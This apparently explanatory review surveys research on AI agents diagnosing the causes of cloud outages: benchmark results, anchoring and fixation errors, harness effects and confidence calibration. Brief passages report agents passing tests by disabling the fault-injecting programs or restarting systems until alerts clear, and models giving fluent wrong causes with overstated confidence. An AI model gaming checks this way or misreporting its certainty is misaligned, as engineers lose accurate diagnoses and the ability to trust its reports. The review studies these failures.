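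More investigation does not reliably help on this test. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30 percent. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that kept investigating tended to add side effects, or the tool that had injected the fault, to their lists of suspected causes, which lowered their scores. Some of that penalty comes from the scoring rule, but a responder who receives five suspected causes instead of one also loses time.

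### What noise does

Clark and colleagues ran each problem with and without unrelated background errors to measure how much the errors mislead an agent. They tested Claude Code, Codex and a specialist agent called Stratus, with three attempts at every problem. In the runs with background errors, they set off two unrelated disturbances, such as a program crashing and restarting by itself, every five minutes.

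| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, quiet system | Right diagnosis, noisy system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% |

Three of the four lost about ten points. The noise was mild and cleared up without help, so a serious outage in a large data center could well lower their scores by more.

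The type of fault mattered even more. On the 34 problems Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, Codex diagnosed 76.5 percent correctly on a quiet system. On 13 problems of kinds the older benchmarks lacked, it diagnosed 25.6 percent correctly. In one of these, reads from a disk sometimes failed. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk.

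Thirteen problems are too few to give precise figures. Claude Code did better on them with noise (51.3 percent) than without (38.5 percent), which is hard to explain except by chance. But the overall drop is large, and it fits the common-sense expectation that agents do best on the faults that existing benchmarks cover.

### One model, seven scores

The same model can score very poorly on one test and almost perfectly on another. On *RCA Bench*, from the telemetry software company Edge Delta, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score a perfect 1.000 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.991. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.967 there but 56.2 percent on ITBench-AA, where it leads. GPT-5.5 has results on enough tests to show the full range. RCAEval, in the first and fifth rows of the table, is a set of 270 cases in which researchers broke open-source demonstration services.

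| Test | Software around GPT-5.5 | Score out of 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval | RCA-Agent | 1.9 | Huang and colleagues |
| OpenRCA | RCA-Agent | 31.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| OpenRCA | Codex | 44.9 | Huang and colleagues |
| ITBench-AA | Standard test harness | 46 | Artificial Analysis and IBM |
| RCAEval | Codex | 57.4 | Huang and colleagues |
| OpenRCA | Codex with learned history | 58.0 | Huang and colleagues |
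| RCA Bench | Same data and shell for every model | 91.7 | Edge Delta |

These scores differ partly because they don't all measure the same thing. The most striking difference comes from the harness. RCA-Agent, which was built for OpenRCA, almost never produced a completely correct answer on RCAEval, while Codex with the same model did so more than half the time. But a general coding agent isn't always better. On OpenRCA, DeepSeek-V4 scored 28.0 percent in RCA-Agent and 20.2 percent in Codex.

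The amount of data preparation also matters. On OpenRCA, the agent has to find evidence in 523 million lines of telemetry. In Sivko's test, ordinary software had already matched up the signals and reduced them to about 9,800 tokens (a few thousand words), including the record of the Chaos Mesh experiment. Ten of eleven models, including some small ones, found the experiment. The eleventh named the database as the cause, but the database looked slow only because its response times included the network delay. Sivko concludes that reasoning is "basically solved" and that preparing the data is now the hard part. The evidence for this is thin, as Sivko partly admits, because it comes from one incident and from a company that sells the preparation. But the test does show how much easier diagnosis becomes once someone has selected the relevant facts for the model.

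A test also gets easier when there are fewer possible answers. OpenRCA's 73 components and 28 reasons make 2,044 possible pairs, although each incident belongs to only one of the three systems and the agent receives lists of candidates. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, October 2026) went much further by removing the language-model agent. A program collects evidence from the cluster and sorts it by component. A model called Jev, which can only choose from options it receives, then picks the likely source and the best evidence. This pipeline got 80 of 105 diagnoses right, with a median time of 14.6 seconds.

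That 76.2 percent is the score of a pipeline, not an agent, and it comes from five attempts at each of 21 faults, whereas the SREGym study used 90 problems. The collecting program also did much of the diagnosis. In one case, a web server kept running out of memory because a hidden rule had cut its limit from 256 megabytes to 16. The program had already found the mismatch and the rule that matched it before Jev received the case. For every fault, the pipeline either passed all five attempts or failed all five, so rerunning it after a failure would have produced another wrong diagnosis rather than exposing the mistake.

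The score also depends on how many guesses count. Huang and colleagues report how often the full right answer came first and how often it appeared in the top three. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the figure rises from 23.2 to 46.4 percent on the market incidents but stays the same on the telecom incidents. A company that advertises a top-three figure is promising a useful shortlist that someone still has to check. Partial credit also raises the score. On all of OpenRCA, the same agent averages 65 out of 100 when half-right answers earn some marks, compared with 44.9 percent when only complete answers count.

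A model can do well on questions about reliability engineering and still do poorly at finding faults. Rootly, which is building its own AI incident responder, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4 percent on SRE-skills-bench. Clark and colleagues describe that benchmark as a question-and-answer test of domain knowledge. The same model in Claude Code scored 25.9 percent on OpenRCA.

### A wrong answer with a good score

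Some researchers grade diagnoses by how closely the wording matches the official explanation. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) show in *CloudIR-Bench* how this can go wrong. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed sentences that gave away the cause, and had eight language models infer it from the title and a summary. They scored the answers with four methods. Three count shared words and phrases, and the fourth, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning.

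One report covers an outage on July 18, 2022, when Google customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that spreads traffic across servers. The model answered that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". This answer scored well even though it was wrong and would send an engineer to the wrong place.

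Tran and colleagues explain why. Official explanations often take the form "A due to B", where A is what users saw and B is the cause. The summary already contains A, so a model can repeat it in fluent technical language, add a plausible B, and produce an answer that shares most of its words with the right one. The scoring methods give credit for repeating A, which the engineers already knew.

The researchers then checked 375 predicted causes from three of the models by hand. Only 99 (26.4 percent) were right, and only seven of those matched the official cause precisely. GPT-4.1's BERTScores averaged about 80 to 82 out of 100 on the five companies' reports, but only 34 of its 125 hand-checked answers were correct. The models almost never declined to answer, and the checkers classed only 16 of the 276 wrong predictions as cases where the model had held back for lack of evidence.

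The 26.4 percent figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were older, they had no telemetry, and a short summary with the cause removed may not contain enough information for anyone to work out what it was. The scoring problem is more general. A tired engineer skimming a ticket might also accept a wrong diagnosis that describes the symptoms accurately, because it sounds as if it comes from someone who understands the fault.

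### From the test to a real outage

Diagnosis is easier in a benchmark than in a real outage because the researchers have already established that something is wrong and that the problem has an answer, and they have usually broken only one thing. SREGym includes some harder cases, such as a service that stays overloaded after a brief surge because every failed request triggers more retries. In those cases two conditions combine to keep the service down, and no agent identified both. This is worrying if outages tend to have several contributing factors rather than a single root cause.

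Some tests also let agents pass without diagnosing the fault. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench and an older benchmark, AIOpsLab, the programs that cause the faults run inside the cluster, where an agent can find them and switch them off. They add that an agent can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting things until the alert clears. Public incidents may also end up in a model's training data, which is a good reason for Artificial Analysis and IBM to keep 19 of their 59 tasks secret.

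In other ways, though, benchmarks are unfair to the agents. A new engineer would also struggle with an unfamiliar system and no runbook. In one telecom case from Huang and colleagues, the agent found the right time window but blamed a sharp jump in a network-error counter that was always noisy when the system was busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated package in which a program runs), where the reading had risen modestly from almost nothing. Someone who had worked on the system for a month might have known to ignore the counter.

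Agents can acquire this kind of knowledge, and it makes their diagnoses much more accurate. Huang and colleagues built a harness that saves lessons from past diagnoses, both right and wrong, for later use. They gave it benchmark incidents in twelve successive batches. By the last batch, the harness got 83 percent right, averaged over four models, compared with 43 percent when learning was switched off.

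The lessons need checking, however. When the researchers removed the step that tests each new lesson on other incidents, accuracy in the last batch fell to 33 percent, lower than that of the version that had learned nothing. In one cycle, the harness learned to give network anomalies more weight because it had repeatedly missed network faults. It then began to misdiagnose processor and memory faults that it had previously got right. The Kiro team's agent ran a similar risk while it stored corrections without checking them.

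### Accuracy in production

Companies that use these agents have published many figures on speed and volume, but very few on how often the diagnosis was right and how they checked. Counts of resolved incidents don't show diagnostic accuracy, because they include repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. In SREGym, agents that gave a wrong diagnosis still fixed the problem 22 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes they realized their mistake when the first repair failed, and sometimes they recognized a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work.

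The most useful production figure comes from Huang and colleagues, who studied 88 confirmed anomalies that occurred while engineers were making changes at a large, unnamed cloud provider. The right answers came from on-call engineers' feedback and the raw logs. General coding agents with no special preparation ranked the right cause first in 24 percent of cases, averaged over six combinations of model and agent. With the learning harness, the average was 74 percent.

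This result is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own product, and the sample may be smaller than it looks. They used the earlier four-fifths of each dataset for learning and the last fifth for testing. If they did the same here, the result is based on about 18 incidents. All of them happened during a change, which gives the agent an obvious place to start.

The answers counted as correct in production also depend on human judgment. Huang and colleagues describe an incident at the same company in which an engineer saw database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The cause was an overloaded processor in another container, and the drop in sessions was incidental. If the company had recorded the database as the cause during that half hour, an agent that gave the same wrong answer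 would have been scored as correct.

Most of these results lack a human score on the same incidents. Huang and colleagues come closest to providing one. They sampled cases their harness got wrong because the telemetry was too tangled to show a pattern, and found that human operators had also failed to diagnose more than 75 percent of them. The sample covers only the hardest cases, so it doesn't show whether an experienced on-call engineer, with the same data and the same few minutes, would have scored above 74 percent.

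## Why do AI agents settle on a wrong cause?

Claude keeps misdiagnosing one type of outage at Anthropic, always in the same way. Palcuie used it at QCon as the main example of what the model still gets wrong.

The outage involves the KV cache, which stores work that a language model would otherwise have to repeat. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Reprocessing that text every time would waste a lot of computation, so the servers process the whole prompt once, save the intermediate results and reuse them for each new token. This first pass, called prefill, takes a lot of computation. The cache can take up gigabytes, and Palcuie describes it as fragile. If the servers lose it, they suddenly have to redo the prefill for many prompts, with no computing power set aside to do so.

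On Palcuie's graph of such an outage, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both lines drop together. (The published transcript labels the first line "filter requests", probably a mishearing of "prefill requests", which would count work inside the system rather than people using it.) Whenever Palcuie asked Claude about the graph, it said that request volume had gone up and that Anthropic had a capacity problem and needed more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. A correction in one conversation doesn't change the model, so it tends to make the same mistake in the next session unless someone writes the lesson into a file that the agent reads. Palcuie says that writing the lesson down works for the cache, but that Claude still confuses correlation with causation everywhere else.

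Claude's answer is plausible because heavy traffic often makes requests and errors rise together, and a graph of only those two metrics can't rule out traffic as the cause. But the two possible causes would have different effects elsewhere in the system. The comparison below is an invented example, not part of Palcuie's talk.

| Measurement | If more users arrived | If the servers lost the cache |
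|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving from users | Rise before the errors | Level at first, then perhaps higher as programs retry |
| Share of prompt text found in the cache (hit rate) | Roughly steady at first | Falls sharply before the errors |
| Prompt text processed from scratch per user request | Roughly steady at first | Jumps |
| Errors after adding servers | Fall | May fall, but the new servers start with empty caches |

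The hit rate is the best way to tell the two explanations apart, provided the engineer also checks when it fell. A large surge of users can also lower the hit rate by pushing saved results out of memory, but only after the surge has begun.

Willison (2026) quotes the Claude Code team as saying that it runs alerts on its prompt cache hit rate and declares an incident when the rate is too low. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how a release from LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to language models, broke prompt caching for some customers in July. Hit rates fell from roughly 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and the extra work raised the customers' daily spending two- to threefold. Someone who saw only the bill could easily have concluded that people were using the model more.

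Palcuie doesn't say whether Claude could query the hit rate when it made these diagnoses. If it could, it did not check the one measurement that would distinguish between the rival explanations.

### Misread data and narrow searches

A single engineer's story cannot show which mistakes are typical. Kim and colleagues looked for patterns in all 1,675 runs from their OpenRCA tests. Even the best of the five models rarely gave a perfect answer in those tests.

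Kim and colleagues had too many runs to read by hand, so they used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, to describe the failures in each one. They merged these descriptions into 12 categories. Claude Code then went through the runs again and answered a yes-or-no question for each category, such as whether the agent under study had skipped a relevant metric or component. The researchers say they verified every classification before including it in the taxonomy. It isn't clear whether they checked thousands of individual labels or just the categories, and they don't report how often the human checkers disagreed with the model, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

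The most common failure, in 71.2 percent of runs, was misreading data. The agent retrieved a result and then interpreted it in a way that was coherent but didn't match the numbers. In 63.9 percent, the agent didn't search thoroughly. Agents had lists of candidate components and types of metric, but some examined only processor use and never queried the network. In 39.9 percent, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause, usually because it stopped at the first abnormal thing it found. In 18.6 percent, it accepted a finding without checking it against another source. One run could show several of these failures. Other failures included faulty code, poor communication between the two models that make up the agent, and running out of memory or steps.

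Kim and colleagues counted failures across all runs without comparing the runs that reached the right answer with those that didn't, so the most common failure may not be the most harmful. Their attempts to fix the failures show more clearly which ones are hard to remove.

The first attempted fix was to change the agent's instructions. Two versions were tested using Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the bank incidents, and neither meaningfully improved its diagnoses. One version required an explicit hypothesis for every type of metric. The agent searched more widely and considered things it had previously ignored, such as memory use, but it misread the data about as often as before. The other version described the common mistakes and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its written reasoning but still made the same mistakes.

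The researchers then changed how the two models communicate. Normally the planning model receives only a summary of the results of the coding model's program, so it can't detect when the program answers a slightly different question from the one it sent. In the new version, the planning model also received the code and its full output, including error messages, and the coding model received the planning model's analysis and the overall goal. Communication failures fell by as much as 15 percentage points, and runs took 22.3 percent less time.

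Accuracy barely improved. On what appears to be a set of 41 bank incidents, the number of perfect answers rose from 0 to 2 for GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 for Solar Pro 2. Increases this small could easily be chance. The fall in communication failures is more convincing because it was measured over many more steps.

An agent can also misread evidence that it has created. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of 11 models, agents sometimes used the wrong port when checking whether a service was reachable. The connection failed because of that mistake, but an agent could then treat the failure as a symptom of the outage.

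### Anchoring and failure to update

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reason when they don't have to write code or search raw data, the tasks behind many of the failures in Kim's tests. Each model received a list of alerts extracted by ordinary software, could look up how the parts of the system were connected, and had to rank the three most likely causes. Every case had exactly one fault. The researchers ran six open models 48,000 times, using three methods: answering in a single pass, alternating between reasoning and looking things up, or writing a plan and then carrying it out.

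Even with this help, the models did badly. The best, Qwen 3 32B, included the full correct answer in its three guesses at most 36 percent of the time on one dataset and 9 percent on the other. All six models are old now, and some were very small even at the time of the study. The researchers chose open models because a company can run them on its own machines without sending out private data.

To find out why the models failed, the researchers listed 16 reasoning failures from a sample of 170 runs, then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 runs for them. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the GPT-5 results and report a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

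Their definitions separate anchoring from failing to update, which people often lump together. An agent is anchoring if it settles on one hypothesis early and doesn't explore reasonable alternatives. It fails to update if it keeps a claim after later evidence has contradicted it. For example, an agent blames Redis, a fast data store, for discarding data, and still blames it in the final answer after a lookup shows that Redis is normal. An agent can anchor without encountering contrary evidence, because it never looks for any.

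GPT-5 flagged these failures in the following shares of runs:

| Failure | Single pass | Reason and look up | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Causal link without support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Invented evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Repetition without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
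| Anchoring | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Failure to update | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |

The figures for anchoring and updating are low in a single pass partly because of how the two are defined, since a model that looks nothing up has little chance to explore and receives no later evidence.

Four less common failures predicted a wrong answer: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45 percent less likely. Weak evidence, by contrast, often accompanied a correct answer. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that agents give three hypotheses. An agent with one good idea had to invent two more, and the judge marked those down.

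These are correlations, and a confusing incident could produce both the anchoring and the wrong answer. The judge, GPT-5, was also instructed to treat the right answer as context and not to flag a failure merely because the agent disagreed with it. It apparently had the right answers, which may have made it more likely to find anchoring in wrong diagnoses, as hindsight can for a human reviewer.

Failure to update looks rare in the table because the figures include runs in which no contrary evidence turned up. An on-call engineer needs to know what the agent does when such evidence does turn up. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers long tasks in general, 68 failed runs (72 percent) contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the problem surfaced. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and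 carried on. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next step but kept the belief behind it, so they repeated the same loop in another form. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem because they exclude runs in which an agent caught its mistake and succeeded.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) avoids that bias by including successful sessions. Agents ran experiments to find out what was wrong with an organism and then tried to rescue it. In 91 percent of sessions they found evidence that could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, but only 30 percent of the diagnoses in those sessions were right. Some rescues worked despite a wrong diagnosis, as some repairs did in SREGym.

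The best evidence from outages comes from *Beyond Fault Localization*, in which Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 incidents from a test system that sells train tickets. Two of the researchers coded all 154 failed runs of one agent by hand. They use the term "anchor lock" for cases where an agent keeps an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence, which is almost exactly what De Keyser and Woods meant by a fixation error. It occurred in 34.6 percent of the failures with Qwen3.5-Plus and 28.0 percent of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent trusted the loudest signal in 32.7 and 42.0 percent, respectively. In a case from another of their test systems, a slow disk on a storage machine was delaying requests. The agent fixed on an advertising service that was always noisy, and it never examined the storage machines.

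### How far this resembles human fixation

AI agents can behave much like fixated people. An agent that blames the advertising service and looks no further is making the "this and only this" error. One that checks every processor but never the network is making the "everything but this" error. Agents can also wander, as Rudolph's doctors did. Lu and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones and kept straying to services the fault had not affected. If the French health authority is right that fixated people don't notice their fixation, the failed warning in Kim's experiment also has a human parallel.

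People who are stuck also tend to choose tests that can only confirm what they already think. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports the same tendency in language models that had to discover a hidden rule. As with people, the more a model favored confirming tests, the less often it succeeded, though recent models that reason at greater length showed less of this bias. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents chose confirming actions in only about half of their turns, and they tried to disprove their hypothesis more often when they had started out uncertain.

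An agent that isn't trying to confirm a hypothesis can still choose poor tests. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, only 24.1 percent of the agents' experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2 percent of experiments picked at random. Agents that choose tests this poorly will only occasionally check something like the cache hit rate.

The cache case, however, isn't clearly fixation. Palcuie describes Claude giving the same wrong first answer on separate occasions, not sticking with it despite new evidence within one investigation. The difference affects the remedy. A colleague who arrives late can often help a fixated engineer reconsider because the colleague hasn't committed to the theory. A fresh session of the same model also starts without a theory, but it may well make the same first guess.

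AI agents and people can fixate on a wrong diagnosis for different reasons. People may do so because of stress, public commitment, or confidence that makes them discount new results. An agent isn't tired and has no reputation to protect. It may keep a wrong hypothesis because its own earlier text influences what it writes next, because the contrary evidence is buried in a long record, or because it doesn't know what a metric means. The transcript would look much the same in all three cases. The agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to the cause either, since it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

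Experiments that change one thing at a time can narrow down the reasons agents settle on a wrong cause. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models on search tasks. Changing the order of the search results affected all eight. On the study's anchoring measure, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5. When the agents received all the evidence at once, order made a difference of at most one point for seven of them. This suggests that the order of results affected those seven mainly by changing what they chose to read, rather than by making them give too much weight to what they read first. The effect of planting a hypothesis varied more between models. It strongly biased GPT-5.6 Sol (42.0) but not Opus 5 (−2.0).

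Other models go wrong after reading the evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models a conclusion and then a fact that weakened it. GPT-5 mini identified that the fact weakened the conclusion 95.4 percent of the time, but gave the correct revised answer only 20.3 percent of the time. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering reduced the bias.

An agent can keep a belief it should have dropped because it never opens the right log, or because it reads the log and doesn't change its answer. There may be other ways, but the first problem calls for a better search, while the second calls for something that forces the agent to reconcile its answer with the log. Neither experiment involved a failing service, so we can't tell from them which problem is more common during outages.

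### Is the harness to blame?

Kim and colleagues think the fault lies mainly with the agent's architecture, meaning the harness and the way it divides the work, because five models using the same harness made the same kinds of mistakes. The models came from different companies and differed widely in ability and price, but all five misread data in at least 66 percent of runs and searched incompletely in at least 53 percent.

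The conclusion doesn't follow, because the five models also shared a set of incidents and whatever weaknesses language models have in common. An experiment with only one harness cannot separate these explanations. The models also weren't equally prone to every failure. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped cross-checking in 35.4 percent of runs, compared with 11.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues do acknowledge that their taxonomy may not apply to other agents.

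GPT-5.5, a newer model, scored far higher in nearly the same harness than any of the five models Kim tested, so the harness was not the main limit. It scored higher still in the Codex harness, so the harness mattered too. These scores don't show whether GPT-5.5 misreads data less often or makes up for it in some other way.

Lu and colleagues come closer to a proper comparison because they varied both. Nine agents running on the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, named the right service in 42.6 to 79.6 percent of incidents. OpenRCA's own agent, the one Kim used, scored 46.6 percent, which Lu and colleagues attribute to it committing to an answer as soon as it can produce one. The three best agents were general-purpose ones that kept querying the data as evidence came in. All five agents designed for root cause analysis did worse than those three.

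The researchers then kept one of the three best agents, ThinkDepth.ai, and replaced Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy rose from 79.2 to 90.0 percent. The gain was largest on incidents where the symptom was far from the fault. When the two were four steps apart, Qwen got 66.0 percent right and Sonnet 96.8 percent. Sonnet also acted on the previous result in 54.3 percent of its steps, compared with 24.9 percent for Qwen.

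The 37-point spread between harnesses and the 10.8-point gain from the new model both depend on which harnesses and models the researchers picked. The specialist agents also had different access to the data, so the larger spread doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model. Lu and colleagues call the model the dominant factor among the top three agents, which were only 2 points apart. A bad harness can evidently make a capable model perform much worse, but once the harness lets the model investigate freely, a better model seems to help more than further changes to the harness.

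Kim's view has more support when it comes to the kinds of mistake agents make. On a second set of incidents, Lu and colleagues ran six agents with two models each and compared how often each type of failure appeared. The failure profiles of two different models in the same harness had an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical proportions, compared with 0.77 for different harnesses. This suggests that a panel of models from different companies may not catch each other's errors if they all work through the same harness.

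Changing the model still makes some failures much more or less common. Lu's percentages describe only failed runs, and Sonnet failed about half as often as Qwen, so the figures here are converted into counts over the same 500 incidents. Anchor lock fell from 36 cases with Qwen to 14 with Sonnet. Misreading what a signal meant, for example by confusing the calling service with the one it called, fell from 64 cases to 43. But Sonnet more often reported a cause outside the permitted options, in 41 cases compared with 21. Lu and colleagues see this as a downside of a stronger ability to make connections.

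Riddell's results also suggest that the harness isn't the only cause of misdiagnosis. Their agents were deliberately simple, yet they made mistakes about what a metric meant, or which component had only reported a problem, about as often with one method as with another. The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the team's own summary, concludes that progress requires better reasoning and not just more agentic structure. Kim concludes nearly the opposite, although Riddell's small models were probably the least able to benefit from a more elaborate harness.

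Lu and colleagues also tested a fix, DiagGuard, which worked better than Kim's prompts. This add-on shows the agent what data exists before its first query, has it review a list of common diagnostic mistakes, and makes it reconcile its draft answer with the evidence before committing to it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, and the largest gain went to an agent that had started at only 3.5 percent. DiagGuard consists of prompts and tools, so Kim's failure with two prompts on one weak model doesn't show that instructions are useless.

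But DiagGuard did not reduce how often agents misread signals, which happened in 11.8 percent of runs without it and 13.6 percent with it. The difference is too small to show that DiagGuard made misreading more common. Kim's prompts had the same limitation, and Lu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that DiagGuard helps the agent obtain evidence but does not fully correct how the agent interprets it.

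## Can an operator rely on the agent's stated confidence?

Agents still misread evidence even when the harness helps them find it, so the on-call engineer has to judge how far to trust each diagnosis. The same ticket can contain three signals of confidence: a number the model states, such as 0.9; how sure or hesitant its prose sounds; and a score computed by software outside the model, for example from how many of the agent's queries succeeded or whether repeated runs agree. These signals fail in different ways, and no published study appears to show that any of them is reliable for a current agent in a live outage.

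### Calibration and separation

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the diagnoses that get 0.8, 80 percent should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort diagnoses into bins with similar scores and, for each bin, take the gap between the average score and the share of diagnoses that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

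ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here n is the total number of diagnoses and nᵢ is the number in bin i.

Suppose an agent makes 100 diagnoses. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 36 of those (60 percent) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those (50 percent) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1. Weighting each gap by its share of the diagnoses gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

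Of the 100 diagnoses, 56 are right. An agent that labeled every diagnosis 0.56 would have an ECE of zero, but an engineer couldn't use the label to tell which diagnoses were right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about any constant score in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. A useful score also has to be higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

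| Labels on the same 100 diagnoses | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60 at 0.9 (36 right), 40 at 0.6 (20 right) | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| All 100 at 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| The 56 right ones at 0.9, the 44 wrong ones at 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The labels in the bottom row have the worst calibration but are by far the most useful, because after a few dozen incidents an engineer would learn that 0.9 means right and 0.6 means wrong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test on medical questions. Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but its scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.811). Recalibration, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score in the past, can repair a model like that, but it cannot help when the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

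### An early attempt at Microsoft

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tried to attach calibrated scores to machine diagnoses of cloud incidents. They didn't ask the model that made the diagnosis how sure it was. They had GPT-4 act as a separate judge and gave it, on average, about 15 similar past incidents with known causes. The method had three steps:

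1. The judge wrote an analysis of whether the past incidents gave it enough evidence to assess the new one, then answered yes or no. It did this repeatedly, and the share of yes answers became one score.
2. The judge compared the proposed cause with the past incidents and rated it for truthfulness, support and useful detail. The average rating became another score.
3. A program used 2,000 incidents to find the way of combining the two scores that gave the lowest ECE. The researchers then tested the result on 3,000 others.

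The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.053 and 0.084 for five combinations of diagnosing model and amount of history. Using only the judge's rating of the cause, without fitting it to past results, gave an ECE between 0.261 and 0.459. Asking first whether there was enough evidence helped because, with little history, the judge tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones.

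A low ECE doesn't prove that the scores were useful. GPT-4's own diagnoses were right 43.4 percent of the time, so giving every diagnosis a score of 0.434 would also have produced an ECE near zero. The human ratings are more persuasive. People rated 86 percent of the GPT-4 diagnoses that scored between 0.8 and 1 as clearly or very similar to the real cause, about twice the overall rate. This comparison is loose, because in the main test GPT-4 itself judged whether diagnoses matched the recorded causes. The models are also long obsolete. Still, the study suggests that checking a diagnosis against a large stock of past incidents can produce a useful confidence score.

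### Numbers that models state

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well a current model's stated confidence matches its accuracy in diagnosing cloud outages. The closest 2026 study, *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on recordings of Wi-Fi traffic from places where users had reported problems. The study had 104 expert reviews of 87 recordings. In 71 percent of cases, the model stated a confidence of exactly 0.95, regardless of the case's difficulty.

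By the study's measure, the model's diagnoses were wrong 16.3 percent of the time, so its stated confidence of 0.95 was somewhat too high on average. But that confidence barely varied, like the 0.56 label, and its AUROC for picking out the cases that needed review was 0.57. The reference answers came partly from Claude models, which makes the exact error rate uncertain, and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer current. Neither affects the finding that the model kept repeating the same number.

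Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks with many steps, which are closer to an AI incident responder's work. At each step, they asked the agent how likely it was to succeed at the whole task. On 300 questions that required searching for information, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step. Its forecasts were 24.5 percentage points too high early on and 60.8 points too high late in a run, although the late figure comes from only 13 readings. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, but its forecasts were worse calibrated. A team that upgrades to a more accurate model can't assume that the new model's confidence scores are better too.

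The researchers also ran two small open models on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. For both, a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far was better than the agent's own. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.293, so its higher forecasts tended to accompany failure. Recalibration made these forecasts nearly constant because there was no useful ranking to preserve. The two models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the step where they made their first mistake, and they went on to succeed in no more than a tenth of those tasks.

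These results don't carry over directly to outages. The models were small, and on the search questions the number of steps barely predicted whether Gemini would succeed. But Lu's team found that failed incident investigations also ran longer than successful ones, so a long investigation that ends in a confident diagnosis deserves some suspicion.

### Scores computed from the record

Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe a diagnostic assistant that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and posts its findings in a company's incident channel. In their prototype, the model gave a confidence score, but the score was uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario. They replaced it with a label that ordinary software computes from the share of the agent's tool calls that succeeded and the number of background sources that contributed (runbooks, similar past incidents, and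 notes about the affected subsystem).

| Tool calls that succeeded | No background source | One source | Two or three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
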